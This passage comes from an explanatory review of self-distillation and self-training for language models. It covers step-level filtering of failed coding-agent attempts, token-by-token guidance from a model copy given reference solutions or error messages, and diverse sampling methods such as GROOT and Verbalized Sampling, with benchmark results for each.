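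Lee and Liang also applied the checks at test time without training the model, which took up to 168 calls per problem. The trained models needed one call and scored higher in five of six comparisons on mathematics. Several of these differences were only a point or two, so a cautious reading is that training kept most or all of the benefit of selection. Expert iteration kept much less of that benefit in AlpacaFarm.

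### Keeping the good steps of a failed attempt

Software agents may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, and a failed attempt can contain many sensible ones. Slinko and colleagues tested a filter that works on individual steps. A critic, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, labels each step of a failed attempt, and training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \text{everything before step } t)$$

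where $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. The harmful step stays in the text that the student reads, so the student can learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

The training data came from 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts by other agents, and the student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Because the student did not write the attempts, this is distillation from a stronger teacher rather than self-distillation, but the filters work the same way. The test was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix real software issues. Its scores are used here only to compare the filters.

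| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| All attempts, unfiltered | 28.5% |
| Successful attempts only | 30.9% |
| All attempts, without the harmful steps of failed ones | 32.2% |

Filtering whole attempts added 2.4 points, and filtering steps added another 1.3. Both gains are small compared with the gain from imitation. In an earlier test with the same agent software, the student scored 7.0% before training and about 28% after training only on failed attempts, with no steps removed. A student can learn most of what it needs from a strong teacher's attempts, even when they fail.

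The critic found only 28% of the harmful steps in a set of 444 that people had labelled. Also removing the steps it flagged from successful attempts lowered the score to 29.4%, so a step-level filter seems worth using mainly on failed attempts.

### Guidance on every token

A separate line of work from 2026 also goes by the name of self-distillation but selects nothing. The student writes an answer, and a copy of the same model reads that answer with extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution, an error message or an expert's demonstration. The copy then guides the student token by token, as the specialists do in DeepSeek-V4's on-policy distillation:

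$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x, f, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the extra information, $D$ is a measure of divergence, and the copy's probabilities stay fixed during each update. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used reference solutions to mathematics problems and matched GRPO while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used error messages from failed programs, and Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The teacher's advantage comes from the extra information rather than from selecting among samples. The model can learn from the exact point where an answer went wrong, but it needs feedback it can understand.

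### Varied solutions before the filter

A filter can only choose among the solutions the model produces, and RAFT++ had slowed down as its entropy fell. Drawing more samples from a narrow model mostly produces more versions of the same idea. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, September 2026) changed how the model produces its samples rather than the filter.

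They first ask the model for several different approaches to a problem. One method, Verbalized Sampling, requests a list of approaches with an estimated probability for each. The other, GROOT, has the model draw up a tree of the decisions that a solution involves, then choose separate paths from the root to the leaves. Each approach goes into a new prompt as a hidden instruction, and the model writes a full solution as though it had thought of the approach itself. Fine-tuning then pairs the solution with the original prompt, without the instruction. If $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the approaches, the samples come from

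$$\mu(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(y\mid x, a_i)$$

instead of $\pi(y\mid x)$. The difference matters for rare solutions, which selection from $n$ independent samples can make at most $n$ times as likely. A program that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts may become common once the prompt names the right algorithm, so a single round can go much further.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,833 programming problems that it had solved in at most two of 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of them, while independent sampling solved 42, or 60 when the temperature was raised to 1.5. The researchers estimate that independent sampling at this temperature would need about 26 samples per problem to match GROOT's four. These sample counts leave out the extra call that produces the approaches, but that call adds little compared with the difference in samples.

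They then fine-tuned on the correct solutions and tested on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench.

| Training data | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Independent, 4 samples | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Independent, 64 samples at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| GROOT, 4 samples | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 samples | 1.8% | 17.5% |
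| GROOT, wrong solutions only | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling, wrong solutions only | 1.1% | 14.8% |

Varied samples did far better than 16 times as many independent ones. Even the wrong varied solutions gave better results than correct independent ones, and Gurung and colleagues conclude that variety can matter more than correctness. However, the sets of wrong solutions were probably many times larger than the sets of correct ones, because nearly all of the 7,332 samples on these hard problems were wrong. In a second task, planning the next passage of a story, the researchers used datasets of equal size. Training on GROOT's worst plans still beat training on the best independent ones, but by a much smaller margin. With eight attempts, 7.5% of passages had a good plan, compared with 6.8%. Training on GROOT's best plans gave 10.6%.

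This finding is compatible with the large harm that Zhou and colleagues attribute to training on wrong programs. Their model could already solve many of the problems, so it gained from producing correct solutions more often. A model that almost never solves a problem may gain more from learning a different approach, even if the program it learns from contains a bug. On the hard problems, filtering for correctness still added about 2.7 points at 64 attempts with either method.

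Training on varied solutions of its own helped the small model more than training on a larger model's solutions. It solved 13.4% of the hard problems in 64 attempts after learning from solutions that Qwen3-235B wrote independently of one another. It solved 22.8% after learning from its own outputs, generated with Verbalized Sampling under the same limit on answer length.

The varied data was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After policy-gradient training, the model first fine-tuned on GROOT's solutions solved 18.0% of the hard problems in 64 attempts, compared with 10.9% for the model fine-tuned on four independent samples per problem and 11.4% for the model with no prior fine-tuning. The advantage may depend on the model, however. With Nvidia's Nemotron3-Nano-4B, reinforcement learning reached about the same level from every starting point, but got there sooner with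 the varied data.
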